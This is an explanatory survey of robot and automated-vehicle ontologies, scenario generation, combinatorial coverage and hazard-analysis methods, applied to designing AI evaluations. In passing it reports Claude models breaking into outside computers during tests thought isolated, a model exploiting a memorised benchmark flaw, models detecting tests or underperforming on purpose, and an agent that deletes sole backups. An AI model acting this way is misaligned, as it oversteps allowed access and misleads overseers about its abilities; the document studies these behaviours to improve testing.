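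Olszewska, Carbonera and colleagues point out in *Ontology for Autonomous Robotics* that a behaviour need not be designed. A robot that loops without reaching its waypoint is also behaving. This concept of behaviour suits AI agents that do something nobody asked for.

The same standard defines an object's environment as the things that take part in an event and could interact with that object. By this definition, the outside computers that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were part of the models' environment, even though the testers believed the network was closed.

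It was hard to agree on terms. Olszewska and colleagues list four senses of "behaviour", three each of "function" and "goal", and two of "task". Balakirsky and colleagues call "task" particularly problematic, since people often use it both for what the operator wants and for what the robot does to achieve it. In their 2017 draft for the task standard, a goal is the end state the operator wants, and a task is the robot's version of that goal, broken into subgoals. Both are abstract, whereas a robot's behaviour is a process that happens at a certain time. A robot has capabilities and can solve tasks. A task depends on the environment and on the platform, meaning the robot's physical and functional properties.

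The family doesn't always use a word in the same sense. Fiorini and colleagues define an interaction as involving two agents, one of which acts and causes the other to react. A robot can interact with a cup just by detecting it under the definition Gonçalves and colleagues use. A cup isn't an agent, so counts of "interactions" under the two definitions would not be comparable.

Balakirsky and colleagues also describe how a research team used a formal vocabulary to buy equipment. The team runs Eve, a laboratory robot at the University of Manchester, and needed new devices for work on human cells. It used EXACT, an ontology of experimental actions, to describe the steps it wanted to carry out, such as adding 20 to 100 nanolitres of a named compound to a cell culture. The team found a machine that could move such small volumes. But EXACT had no terms for how the machine had to connect to Eve,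 and the suppliers misunderstood that requirement. The machine arrived without the necessary access to its maker's software, and the team had to negotiate again. Balakirsky and colleagues use the case to argue for a common standard. It also illustrates how a precise description can mislead when its vocabulary lacks terms for something important.

### Four robots and a breakfast

*An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what evaluators might want. Its ontology, OntoBOT, connects a task to its actions, the actions to objects in an environment, and the objects to what a particular robot can do with them. It takes most of its terms from existing ontologies, including DOLCE, and adds only three classes and seven relations.

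In OntoBOT an affordance depends on both the object and the robot. A drawer may be openable, but that only helps a robot with a capability that enables opening. Martorana and colleagues tested the ontology on two activities in a household kitchen, preparing breakfast and reorganising the kitchen afterwards. They asked six questions:

1. Which objects does preparing breakfast involve, and what do they afford?
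2. In what order do the actions come?
3. Which capabilities does an activity require?
4. Which robots can carry out a whole activity?
5. Can a given robot carry out both activities?
6. If not, which capabilities does it lack, and which steps are out of reach?

The answers draw on two knowledge graphs, which are collections of short statements of the form "subject, relation, object". The graph of activities has 421 statements and the graph of robots has 50.

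Take the fourth question for breakfast. A query starts at the activity and finds its three procedures: retrieving tableware, retrieving food and serving food. It follows each procedure to its steps, such as serving milk, and each step to its actions, such as grasping the milk, pouring it into the bowl and putting it down. From the actions it collects the required affordances, *R*:

*R*(breakfast) = {grasping, holding, placing, pouring, opening, closing}

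Another query collects the affordances *A* that each robot's capabilities enable. A robot *r* can do task *T* if nothing is missing:

feasible(*r*, *T*) ↔ *R*(*T*) ⊆ *A*(*r*)

| Robot | What it lacks, according to the results | Breakfast | Reorganising |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIAGo | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| HSR | Pouring | No | Yes |
| UR3 | Opening, closing | No | No |
| Stretch | Holding | No | No |

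Martorana and colleagues compared the two lists outside the ontology, in a separate Python program, because their query software didn't support the necessary command. Neither list uses the relation that records which actions each kitchen object allows, so locking the drawer wouldn't change the answer.

The results also depend on who filled in the robot graph and how. The information about the robots came from manufacturers' material and earlier papers, not from testing them on making breakfast. HSR counts as unable to pour because Martorana and colleagues knew of no report that it could. They describe it as able to open drawers and don't mention closing, yet they credit it with both. They describe Stretch as able to grasp, hold and place objects, with no evidence that it can open, close or pour, but in their results it can grasp, open and close and can't hold. Stretch fails every step under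 either description, but the two descriptions suggest different upgrades.

Martorana and colleagues didn't test whether two people would encode the same kitchen or robot in the same way. The inconsistency over Stretch suggests this is worth testing even for simple physical abilities. They plan to model the state of the kitchen before and after each action. Without that, OntoBOT can indicate that a task is possible but not whether a robot has completed it.

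### Who uses the standards

The original standard had broad support, with 166 experts from 23 nations in its working group, according to NIST's *Standard Knowledge for Robots*. There is less evidence that others then used it. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) includes a table of formal methods for robots and the case studies in which researchers applied them. The table lists no case study for the IEEE ontology, but it lists one for KnowRob, a household-robot ontology, in which a robot sets a table. Also in 2019, four years after the standard appeared, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues observed that many terms in autonomous robotics still lacked an agreed meaning.

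Some projects have used CORA. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) describes a system for the car industry whose knowledge base builds on it. The robot inserts up to 56 small seals into a connector box, a camera checks them, and the system adds a repair task if one is wrong. The survey reports no comparison with a version that lacked the ontology. ROSETTA, an ontology for manufacturing robots, also uses CORA, according to *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* (2022). *An ontology-based approach to data exchanges for robot navigation on construction sites* (2021) links CORA and CORAX to digital models of buildings. Three subgroups were meant to extend CORA to autonomous, industrial and medical robots, but the 2024 survey found that only the one for autonomous robots had been active.

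Limited access is one obstacle to using the IEEE ontologies in evaluations. In 2022, *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* called 1872.2 very promising but noted that the full ontology wasn't public and that the standard printed only parts of it. Evaluators can't import the unreleased rules. Limited adoption may be another obstacle. OntoBOT appeared the year after the IEEE task standard and covers much of the same ground, but Martorana and colleagues mention the IEEE ontologies as earlier work and take their terms from elsewhere.

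The *Robotic Service Ontology* (RoSO) is meant to supplement CORA, which it cites as a normative reference. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, formally published it in April 2026. RoSO covers robots that guide visitors or staff a reception desk. The consortium argues that CORA lacks terms for human–robot interaction, for services and for the knowledge of the surroundings that both require. Developers currently match a service's needs to a robot's functions by reading descriptions in ordinary language, and the consortium wants software to do this while the service runs. RoSO is free to download.

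On 26 March 2026 IEEE moved 1872-2015 to "inactive-reserved" status, an administrative step for standards that haven't been revised within ten years. IEEE had authorised a revision in September 2025, but nobody completed one in the standard's first decade. IEEE has a separate status, "inactive-withdrawn", for standards that a balloting group decides to retire, so the change doesn't mean that experts rejected CORA or that people stopped using it.

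The task standard was also slow, taking seven years from authorisation in February 2017 to approval in February 2024 (IEEE, 2024). The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Industry Activities* lists December 2026 as the projected completion date for a guide to implementing it. Anthropic's safety policy, by comparison, went through eight versions in less than three years. An ontology of AI evaluations that took seven years to approve would describe tests that developers had long since replaced. A single laboratory could revise its own ontology much faster, but its results would be no easier to compare with anyone else's.

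### The disk-space test in robot terms

The test in which an AI agent has to free 50 gigabytes on a server is a fair way to try out these vocabularies. The table matches each part of the test with the nearest term from the IEEE standards, their drafts, SUMO or OntoBOT.

| Part of the test | Nearest term | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Agent | Good, but it isn't a CORA robot, which is a physical device |
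| Its tools and memory | Robot parts | Good as a pattern |
| The server | Environment | Poor in CORAX, better in 1872.2 |
| 50 gigabytes free | Goal | Good |
| Keep the only backups | Constraint | Good |
| A backup and its original | Two objects with the same information | Good if the copies match |
| Write protection | A missing affordance | Partial |
| The operator approves each deletion | Semi-autonomous mode | Good |
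| Pass or fail | Evaluation | Good for one run |
| Elicitation | None | – |
| Pressure on the agent | None | – |
| Propensity | None | – |

SUMO describes backups unexpectedly well because it separates information from the physical things that carry it. An English sentence and its Portuguese translation can express the same proposition, and two copies of a database are two carriers of the same information. The information is lost only when the last carrier is destroyed. A program could use this distinction to find the hazard without a special "backup" class. In practice, last night's backup differs a little from today's database, so someone would still have to decide how much difference is too much.

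Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. The relation for robot parts would also help answer that question. If a tool counts as part of an agent only while it is connected, the record of each run has to list what was connected.

CORAX's environment fits a server poorly because its rules concern regions of space. On a server, the files and machines the agent can reach matter instead, which is closer to the definition in 1872.2. Write protection fits OntoBOT's idea of an affordance, since the agent keeps its ability to delete but the folder is no longer deletable. But OntoBOT's feasibility check ignores the affordances of objects, so protecting the folder would not change the result, and neither would locking the drawer.

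The 2017 draft of the task standard partly covers scoring. It includes measures of acceptable performance, such as whether all parts ended up in the correct positions. A tester could write "50 gigabytes free and no sole backup deleted" as such a measure. The draft terms don't cover how many attempts the agent gets, whether partial progress earns credit, or how to combine many runs into a percentage.

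Elicitation is harder to accommodate. The platform could include the model's version and tools, but not the effort testers put into prompts and repeated attempts, because that is a fact about the testers. The draft also lacks a way to describe pressure on the agent. If the operator adds that the server will crash in two minutes, the draft could record this as a constraint, like its own example of finishing within ten seconds. But a constraint only limits what counts as success. It doesn't represent the possibility that urgency might make the agent careless, which may be the whole point of the test.

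Propensity is the largest gap. A manifested behaviour belongs to one event, while a propensity is a pattern over many:

*p* = P(agent deletes the only backups | it could also free the space safely)

If the agent deletes the backups in 10 of 100 such runs, the estimate is 10%. An ontology could store this figure as a property of the agent, provided it also stored the conditions of the runs, because the probability may differ when the operator is in a hurry or the agent suspects a test. Evaluators would have to add those conditions themselves.

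### From known abilities to unknown ones

A feasibility query about the disk-space agent would be easy to run but almost useless. The task requires listing, moving, compressing and deleting files, which any agent with shell access can do. The difficult part is recognising which files are safe to delete. One could add "recognises a sole backup" to the list of capabilities, but the test is supposed to determine whether the agent has that capability.

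Robot ontologies generally assume that someone already knows what the robot can do. NIST expected that a manufacturing robot with an ontology as its knowledge base could assess a new order from stored facts about its tasks and how much it can lift. *Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities* (2023) starts from the robot's components, but reports that most approaches start from an action and check whether the robot has the right components and capabilities. An evaluator instead has to infer an ability from success or failure at tasks, because no manual lists it.

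OntoBOT's list of requirements could still help with this. If a tester who knows nothing about HSR sees it fail the breakfast task, any combination of the six required abilities might be missing, which leaves 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possibilities. If HSR then reorganises the kitchen successfully, it must lack only the ability to pour, because that task requires the other five. A map from tasks to required abilities can thus help evaluators choose pairs of tests that isolate one ability.

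The deduction only works if the list of requirements is right, and an AI model may succeed in a way the list doesn't cover. GPT-6 Astra did this in ExploitBench by using a flaw it had memorized in training. The disk-space agent might free enough room by compressing old logs, which requires no judgement about backups.

It also assumes that an agent with the required abilities always succeeds. Serving food in OntoBOT takes nine actions. If a robot performs each one correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all nine in about 63% of attempts (0.95⁹). A tester who saw one failure and concluded that an ability was missing would often be wrong. Poor prompting or deliberate underperformance can also cause an AI model to fail.

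OntoBOT's handling of missing information would be the most dangerous part to copy. OWL makes an open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from the ontology may still be true. The Python comparison in effect makes the opposite assumption, so HSR counts as unable to pour because nobody has reported that it can. UR3 counts as unable to open things because its standard configuration doesn't support this, even though researchers have explored it. That is much like testing a language model without good elicitation and recording the ability as absent.

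The mistake does little harm with a household robot, since at worst someone assigns breakfast to another machine, but with a dangerous capability it could lead a company to release a model without the protection it needs. A safer record would distinguish between capabilities that were demonstrated, not found in tests, and untested. HSR's ability to pour would be untested on the evidence Martorana and colleagues give, and the answer about breakfast would change from "no" to "unknown". "Not found" would also need details of the tests behind it, including the number of attempts and the elicitation used.

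## Road and scenario ontologies for testing automated vehicles

The robot ontologies mostly help people match a known machine to a job, whereas engineers who test automated vehicles start with one machine and must choose which of countless situations to test it in. They can't rely on mileage alone, because it would take hundreds of millions of accident-free kilometres to show statistically that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, as Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. So engineers describe the environment formally, generate tests from the description and run most of them in simulators.

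### The conditions a vehicle is built for

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is supposed to work. A manufacturer might specify German motorways in daylight without snow. Testers measure coverage as a share of the situations inside the ODD, since situations outside it don't need a test of normal driving.

*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503), still in its first edition from 2023, sets out a taxonomy for describing an operational design domain (ODD) and rules for formatting the description. The taxonomy's three main branches are scenery, which doesn't move, environmental conditions such as weather, light and connectivity, and dynamic elements such as other road users. ISO's 2022 draft divides these further. For instance, it describes the drivable area by type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and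 surface. A manufacturer can include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in certain circumstances. The standard doesn't cover how to test these conditions or how a vehicle should monitor them. An earlier taxonomy from the British standards body BSI informed ISO 34503, and in 2025 BSI turned that taxonomy into a guide to applying the standard.

ASAM, a standards association in the car industry, has made such descriptions machine-readable with *OpenODD*, which reached version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. It provides a data model for taxonomies and for rules that include or exclude conditions. Software can translate a description between formats, for example from YAML (a structured text format) to a spreadsheet. The 21 organisations that wrote it include Volkswagen, Bosch and the UK's Met Office.

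ASAM's *OpenXOntology* is a more ambitious project that has moved more slowly. It is meant to give all of ASAM's simulation standards common definitions and relations, and is written in OWL, as is the simpler version of the robot ontology CORA. ASAM has released the ontology with worked examples but still lists it as a concept. The industry therefore has a published taxonomy and exchange format, but the ontology meant to underlie them is unfinished.

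### Six layers of a traffic scene

An ODD sets the limits, but a tester also needs to describe individual scenes within them. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, divide a scene as follows:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, vegetation |
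| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadwork signs, a fallen tree on the road |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, a tree that is falling |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, wind, lighting |
| 6. Digital information | The state of a traffic light, messages between vehicles |

In the six-layer model, a tree passes through three layers as it falls, and a traffic light belongs to layer 1 while its current colour belongs to layer 6. Without instructions, people would classify such cases differently from one another. The model grew from four layers to six over several publications, and researchers moved items between layers and renamed them. Scholtes and colleagues wrote eight guidelines with examples to clear up the resulting ambiguities.

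The model has been described as a "flat, informally specified taxonomy". *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds a formal ontology of urban traffic on top of it, adding properties and relations.

By design, the model describes only what an observer could physically detect, so it leaves out goals, values and expected behaviour. This suits a road scene but not a propensity evaluation, where time pressure on the operator may matter as much as the files on the server.

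### From an ontology to a scene

Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer turned to ontologies in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (2017) after trying a simpler method. They had combined database entries to generate scenes for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. Many of the scenes were physically impossible or made no sense, because the database didn't represent what its entries meant.

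Their ontology of German motorways has 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 further rules. The official guidelines for building roads were a major source. A program generates scenes from it in six steps:

1. It builds every permitted road. A layout has compulsory parts, such as two lanes and a hard shoulder, and optional ones, such as barriers or speed limits.
2. It works out how the parts lie relative to each other.
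3. It places vehicles in the available positions and drops duplicates, such as two scenes that differ only in which of two identical cars is in front.
4. It infers what each vehicle could do next.
5. It removes forbidden or invalid combinations, such as a lorry overtaking where the signs prohibit it.
6. It adds the weather.

The fourth step uses rules like this one, for a car *c* in lane *l* with lane *m* to its left:

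in(*c*, *l*) ∧ leftOf(*m*, *l*) ∧ freeBeside(*m*, *c*) ∧ freeAhead(*m*, *c*) → canMoveLeft(*c*)

The program produced 1,016 scenes for a three-lane motorway in good weather, with three vehicles and three positions per lane. Three identical cars can occupy nine positions in 84 ways, so the possible manoeuvres multiply that number by about 12. Bagschik and colleagues also generated 652 road set-ups without traffic. If each allowed about as many scenes as the three-lane example, there would be about 660,000 scenes without varying the weather.

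The main attraction of the method is that engineers can check the classes and rules instead of reviewing all those scenes. But a mistake in a rule affects every scene that uses the rule. For example, the positions don't depend on vehicle size, so the program never generates two motorcycles beside one lorry. It also omits roads that depart from the official guidelines, and the first version didn't implement the layer for temporary changes such as roadworks.

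The fifth step is the riskiest to copy in AI evaluation. Bagschik and colleagues note that a scene in which two cars move into the same gap would be invalid for normal driving, but a tester who wants critical scenes would keep it. An AI evaluator might write a rule that treats "attacks an outside computer" as impossible in an environment marked as isolated. That rule would have excluded the situation in which Claude models broke into real systems.

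Bagschik and colleagues produced only descriptions in words and diagrams. Bogdoll et al. (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, based a 683-axiom ontology on OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's format for describing what happens in a simulated scene. They also wrote a tool that fills in the details of a scenario, such as a car entering fog, because building ontologies by hand is slow and error-prone.

To simulate a scene, testers must replace words like "approaches" with numbers. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), they may first choose combinations of ranges and then draw specific values from each range, often weighted by how common those values are in real traffic. The simulator runs the scene, and a program checks the result, for instance by recording the lowest time to collision. Time to collision is how long two objects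 would take to hit each other if they kept their course and speed.

### Covering every pair

Since nobody can run every combination, the 2025 survey describes combinatorial testing as a cornerstone of this work. The usual form is pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from two different attributes appears in at least one test. The method relies on the idea that most faults occur when just a few conditions coincide.

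The earlier example of a team with five tasks, four environments and six hazards has 120 full combinations but far fewer pairs:

(5 × 4) + (5 × 6) + (4 × 6) = 20 + 30 + 24 = 74

Each test has one task, one environment and one hazard, so it covers three of the 74 pairs. Only one of those three is a pair of task and hazard, and there are 30 such pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 30 tests.

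Thirty tests are also sufficient. Number the tasks 0 to 4, the hazards 0 to 5 and the environments 0 to 3. Test each task with each hazard once, in the environment given by

environment = (task + hazard) mod 4

where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. Task 2 with hazard 5, for example, goes in environment 3. As the hazard number runs from 0 to 5, each task passes through all four environments, and so does each hazard as the task number runs from 0 to 4.

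These 30 tests cover every pair and 25% of triples. If an agent fails in only one combination of all three attributes, and each combination is equally likely to be that one, the suite has a one in four chance of including it. Covering every triple here would take all 120 tests. With more than three attributes, covering every triple takes fewer tests than covering every full combination, but still many more than covering every pair.

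Some measures blend different orders of coverage into one figure. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines the coverage of single categories with that of selected pairs, on the grounds that driving failures often arise from an interaction between context and behaviour:

Cov = α × (weighted single coverage) + (1 − α) × (pair coverage)

Six tests could include every task, environment and hazard in the example, but at most 18 of the 74 pairs. With α = 0.5, the suite would score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 24%, or about 62%. That score alone doesn't show that three-quarters of the pairs had no test, so an evaluator should report the two percentages separately.

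### Does coverage find faults?

Klück and colleagues tested this on two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake. They built an ontology from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. The ontology described the car under test, up to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. Software converted it into a list of attributes, values and constraints, such as a ban on overlapping positions.

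They then compared four ways of choosing tests from that list. One covered every pair, another covered every triple, a third chose at random, and the fourth used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the scenes that come closest to a crash. They ran the random and genetic methods ten times each and distinguished five types of crash.

| Method | Tests per suite | Crashes, brake 1 | Types found | Crashes, brake 2 | Types found |
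|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 39 on average | 2–4 | 34 on average | 3–4 |
| Search | About 1,000 | 198 on average | 2–5 | 397 on average | 3–4 |
| Every pair | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Every triple | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

On the first brake, the suite with 100% pair coverage missed one type of crash, in which the car hits the vehicle in front. The triple suite found it only twice in 21,418 tests, about the same rate as the random suites, which found it once in 9,780. Covering pairs also produced no more crashes than random choice, perhaps partly because a random suite already covered 80% of the pairs.

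The results for the second brake are better evidence for systematic coverage. More than 19,000 random and search tests never produced one type of crash, a frontal collision with the second pedestrian. The pairwise suite produced it once in 978 tests, and the triple suite produced it 286 times. At the triple suite's rate, the random tests alone would have produced about 130, so chance can't explain the difference. Search finds many crashes quickly because it concentrates on weaknesses it has already found, but this can make it miss rarer ones.

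The experiment tested only two brakes, with a single pairwise suite for each. The ontology left out roads and traffic infrastructure, so the suites reached full pair coverage without varying the road. Klück and colleagues didn't check the simulator against real driving, so their results concern faults in simulation and can't establish that higher coverage predicts fewer crashes on the road. In some studies of ordinary software, covering combinations of four to six attributes was enough to reveal all faults, but Klück and colleagues consider the number needed for automated driving an open question.

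More recent work casts doubt on the assumption behind test coverage that one test can stand for similar situations. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined two forms of this assumption. They call a system "rational" if passing a harder test means it would also pass easier ones, and "determinate" if completing a manoeuvre from one starting point means it would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. A car might therefore pass the one test in a category but fail a milder version of the same scene.

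*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites earlier studies in which repeating a test gave different outcomes, both within one simulator and between simulators. An ontology can specify the same scene for two laboratories, but their results may still differ because their simulators handle physics differently.

### Situations missing from the list

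The main objection to all these methods is that they recombine conditions someone has already listed. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", is built around this problem. It covers harm that occurs when no part is broken but the design can't cope with a situation. It distinguishes known situations from unknown ones and requires developers to reduce the risk from hazardous situations of both kinds.

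Testers can't measure how much is missing by counting the failures they have found, because, as *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out, the total number of failures is unknown. But they can use real driving to extend the list. Bagschik and colleagues recommend using their generator alongside real-world data, which can reveal roads that break the guidelines and lead to new rules.

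A log can also give a rough idea of how quickly new situations still turn up. Suppose a fleet drives *n* kilometres without meeting a new kind of hazardous situation. If such encounters are independent and occur at a constant rate, then with 95% confidence

rate < 3 ÷ *n* per kilometre

After ten million kilometres, the rate is probably below three per ten million kilometres. A larger fleet that drives a billion kilometres could still have up to 300 such encounters. The estimate also fails if the fleet moves to a new city or a different climate.

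Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. Some described continually adding road data and generated scenes to their collections, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage was sufficient. They considered coverage alongside mileage targets, certification tests, comparisons with human drivers and engineering experience. The sample is small, and seven of the nine practitioners came through the researchers' existing contacts, but *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts a similar criticism of combinatorial testing, that it lacks a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful.

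Regulators have begun to require manufacturers to use evidence from the road to improve testing. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual test environments are credible and must monitor vehicles after release. A March draft of the rules also required them to describe the ODD and use incidents on the road to refine their list of hazards, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

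One of the two instruments, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months from notification to object. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix interprets the regulation as the first to make manufacturers prove coverage of their ODD, but Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage and so has an interest in that reading.

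### What carries over to AI evaluations

Roads are unusually well suited to an ontology because official guidelines already define their parts, two cars can't occupy the same space, and a simulator can detect a crash automatically. Some AI tests are similar. For example, permissions on a server follow exact rules, and a program can check whether the only backup still exists. It is much harder to write rules for judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon.

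A general-purpose model also lacks a natural boundary. ISO 34503 applies mainly to vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of automation, which drive themselves under stated conditions. A level 5 vehicle can drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is closer to level 5. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) extends the term "ODD" to the target environment of AI systems in general. This extension would work best for a particular deployment, such as a coding agent with fixed tools and permissions.

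Car makers can also exchange simulated roads. The NDS Association, which maintains a standard for vehicle maps, calls ASAM's OpenDRIVE the de facto format for describing these roads. Yet one person interviewed by Song and colleagues said that developers rarely publish comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Common formats have made scenes easier to exchange without making companies' safety results comparable. AI developers do publish scores on shared benchmarks such as ExploitBench, though the scoring can change between reports.

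AI evaluators have one advantage because they can run tests on a real server, while a simulated road only approximates rain, reflections and tyres. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which is not a concern when testing an emergency brake.

Models also vary from run to run. If an agent deletes the backups in 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). Repeating each of the 30 pairwise tests 29 times takes 870 runs, compared with 3,480 for all 120 combinations. For a software agent, it may be practical to skip the pairwise shortcut and run all the combinations, at least while the lists are short.

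Misuse makes the gaps in coverage more serious. In traffic, a rare combination usually stays rare, because road users aren't looking for the combinations that a manufacturer left untested. Someone trying to misuse a model can try combinations until one works, then repeat it or tell others. Past logs are therefore a poor guide to how often a situation will occur once an attacker has found it.

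## Whether engineers find the same hazards

Coverage is measured against a list of hazards that someone has to write. If two competent teams write very different lists, a suite that covers 90% of one may cover far less of the other. Safety engineers have several methods for drawing up hazard lists, and a few researchers have checked whether people who use them find the same hazards.

### Three methods on a train door

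In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) describe a train door simple enough to analyse by hand. A sensor reports the door's position to a controller, which also receives signals about the train's position and about emergencies. The controller sends commands to open or close to an actuator, which moves the door.

The quickest method is a checklist. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, gives examples of hazards under headings such as mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise and ergonomic. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers the hazards of industrial robots, such as an arm that crushes someone against a fixed object. Railways have their own standards, but the ISO 12100 headings also suit a train door. An analyst using them would soon note that the door could trap a passenger's hand or that its wiring could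 give someone a shock. The headings don't help much in working out how the door's software might cause either accident. AI risk lists such as AILuminate are also checklists.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a machine or the steps of a process. A team asks how each could fail and what would follow. For example, if the sensor reports that an open door is closed, the train may leave with the door open. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

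RPN = severity × probability × detectability

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands, whether or not a part is broken. The method has its own manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), and four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a passenger's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an open door on a moving train.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
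3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

The third step uses four prompts. For the command to open the door, they might produce these answers:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given when necessary | The door stays shut during a fire |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The door opens while the train is moving |
| Given at the wrong time | The door opens just before the train stops |
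| Lasts for the wrong time | The command ends too soon and leaves the door half open |

The fourth step can reveal accidents in which every part works. Suppose the train stops short of the platform, the sensors correctly report that it has stopped, and the software opens the door above a drop. An FMEA that considers only broken parts would miss this kind of harm, which ISO 21448 covers for cars.

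The methods also define "hazard" differently. The machinery standards use it to mean a potential source of harm, such as the moving door. STPA uses it to mean a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, such as the door being open while the train moves. Engineers using different methods could therefore list different hazards for the same door even if they agreed about everything that might go wrong.

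### Two hospital teams

In 2009 two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both divided the process into five main steps: starting the drug, prescribing it, giving it, monitoring it, and stopping or continuing it. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. That is about 20% of the 83 different failures the teams found between them.

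Cohen's kappa isn't suitable for this comparison because it needs a fixed set of items for both teams to classify, and nobody knows how many failures both teams missed. Some of the difference between the teams' findings may reflect real differences between their hospitals, and some may come from wording. For instance, someone had to decide whether "wrong dose prescribed" and "dose calculated incorrectly" counted as the same failure.

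In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the teams' work against three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. A consultant who reviewed the results also noticed that the teams had left out checks for allergies and records of the patient's age and weight. Staff don't report every incident, so the reports can reveal failures the teams missed but can't show that the teams found them all.

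Both teams described the process in the same way, which is the most encouraging result for evaluators. Shebl and colleagues also found the same main steps when they followed pharmacists and watched nurses prepare and give the drugs. This suggests that it may be easier to agree on a formal description of a task than on what could go wrong with it.

### The same hazard with a different score

The hospital teams also scored their failures very differently, so they would have chosen different problems to fix first. Evaluators can disagree about scores even when they find the same hazard. For example, two evaluators may both list "the agent deletes the only backups", but one may score its severity as 5 and the other as 9.

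Scores can change even when the people and the list stay the same. In another hospital FMEA, one team scored the same failures in two ways, by averaging the members' individual scores and by agreeing on scores through discussion. The two methods ranked different failures first.

Most of the severity scores that Shebl and colleagues compared with incident reports were between 5 and 7, but staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. One possible reason the researchers give is that people who imagine a failure tend to think of its worst effects, whereas people who report one know what happened to the patient.

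Multiplying the scores can make small disagreements larger. Suppose two failures both have a risk priority number of 192, one from 3 × 8 × 8 and the other from 8 × 3 × 8, where the first factor is severity. Raising the severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216. The scores are rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, and the product of the scores has no clear meaning.

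Disagreement over severity would also affect Hollek and colleagues' weighted coverage. In the measles example, an evaluator who swapped the two weights would report 25% coverage instead of 75%. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the list of hazards and the unweighted coverage alongside the weighted figure.

### Does STPA do better?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes. They analysed the train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took more time. The experiment didn't measure whether students who used the same method found the same requirements. A method could produce a long combined list because each person finds something different.

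In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) compared STPA with three related methods on a hypothetical workplace. STPA matched a benchmark analysis best overall, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, a different analyst used each method, so STPA's better result may be due to its analyst's skill.

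People may not even agree with their own earlier analysis. In a test of STPA and two related methods, three groups of participants did their analyses on two occasions. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate stability and accuracy, with no statistically significant differences between them.

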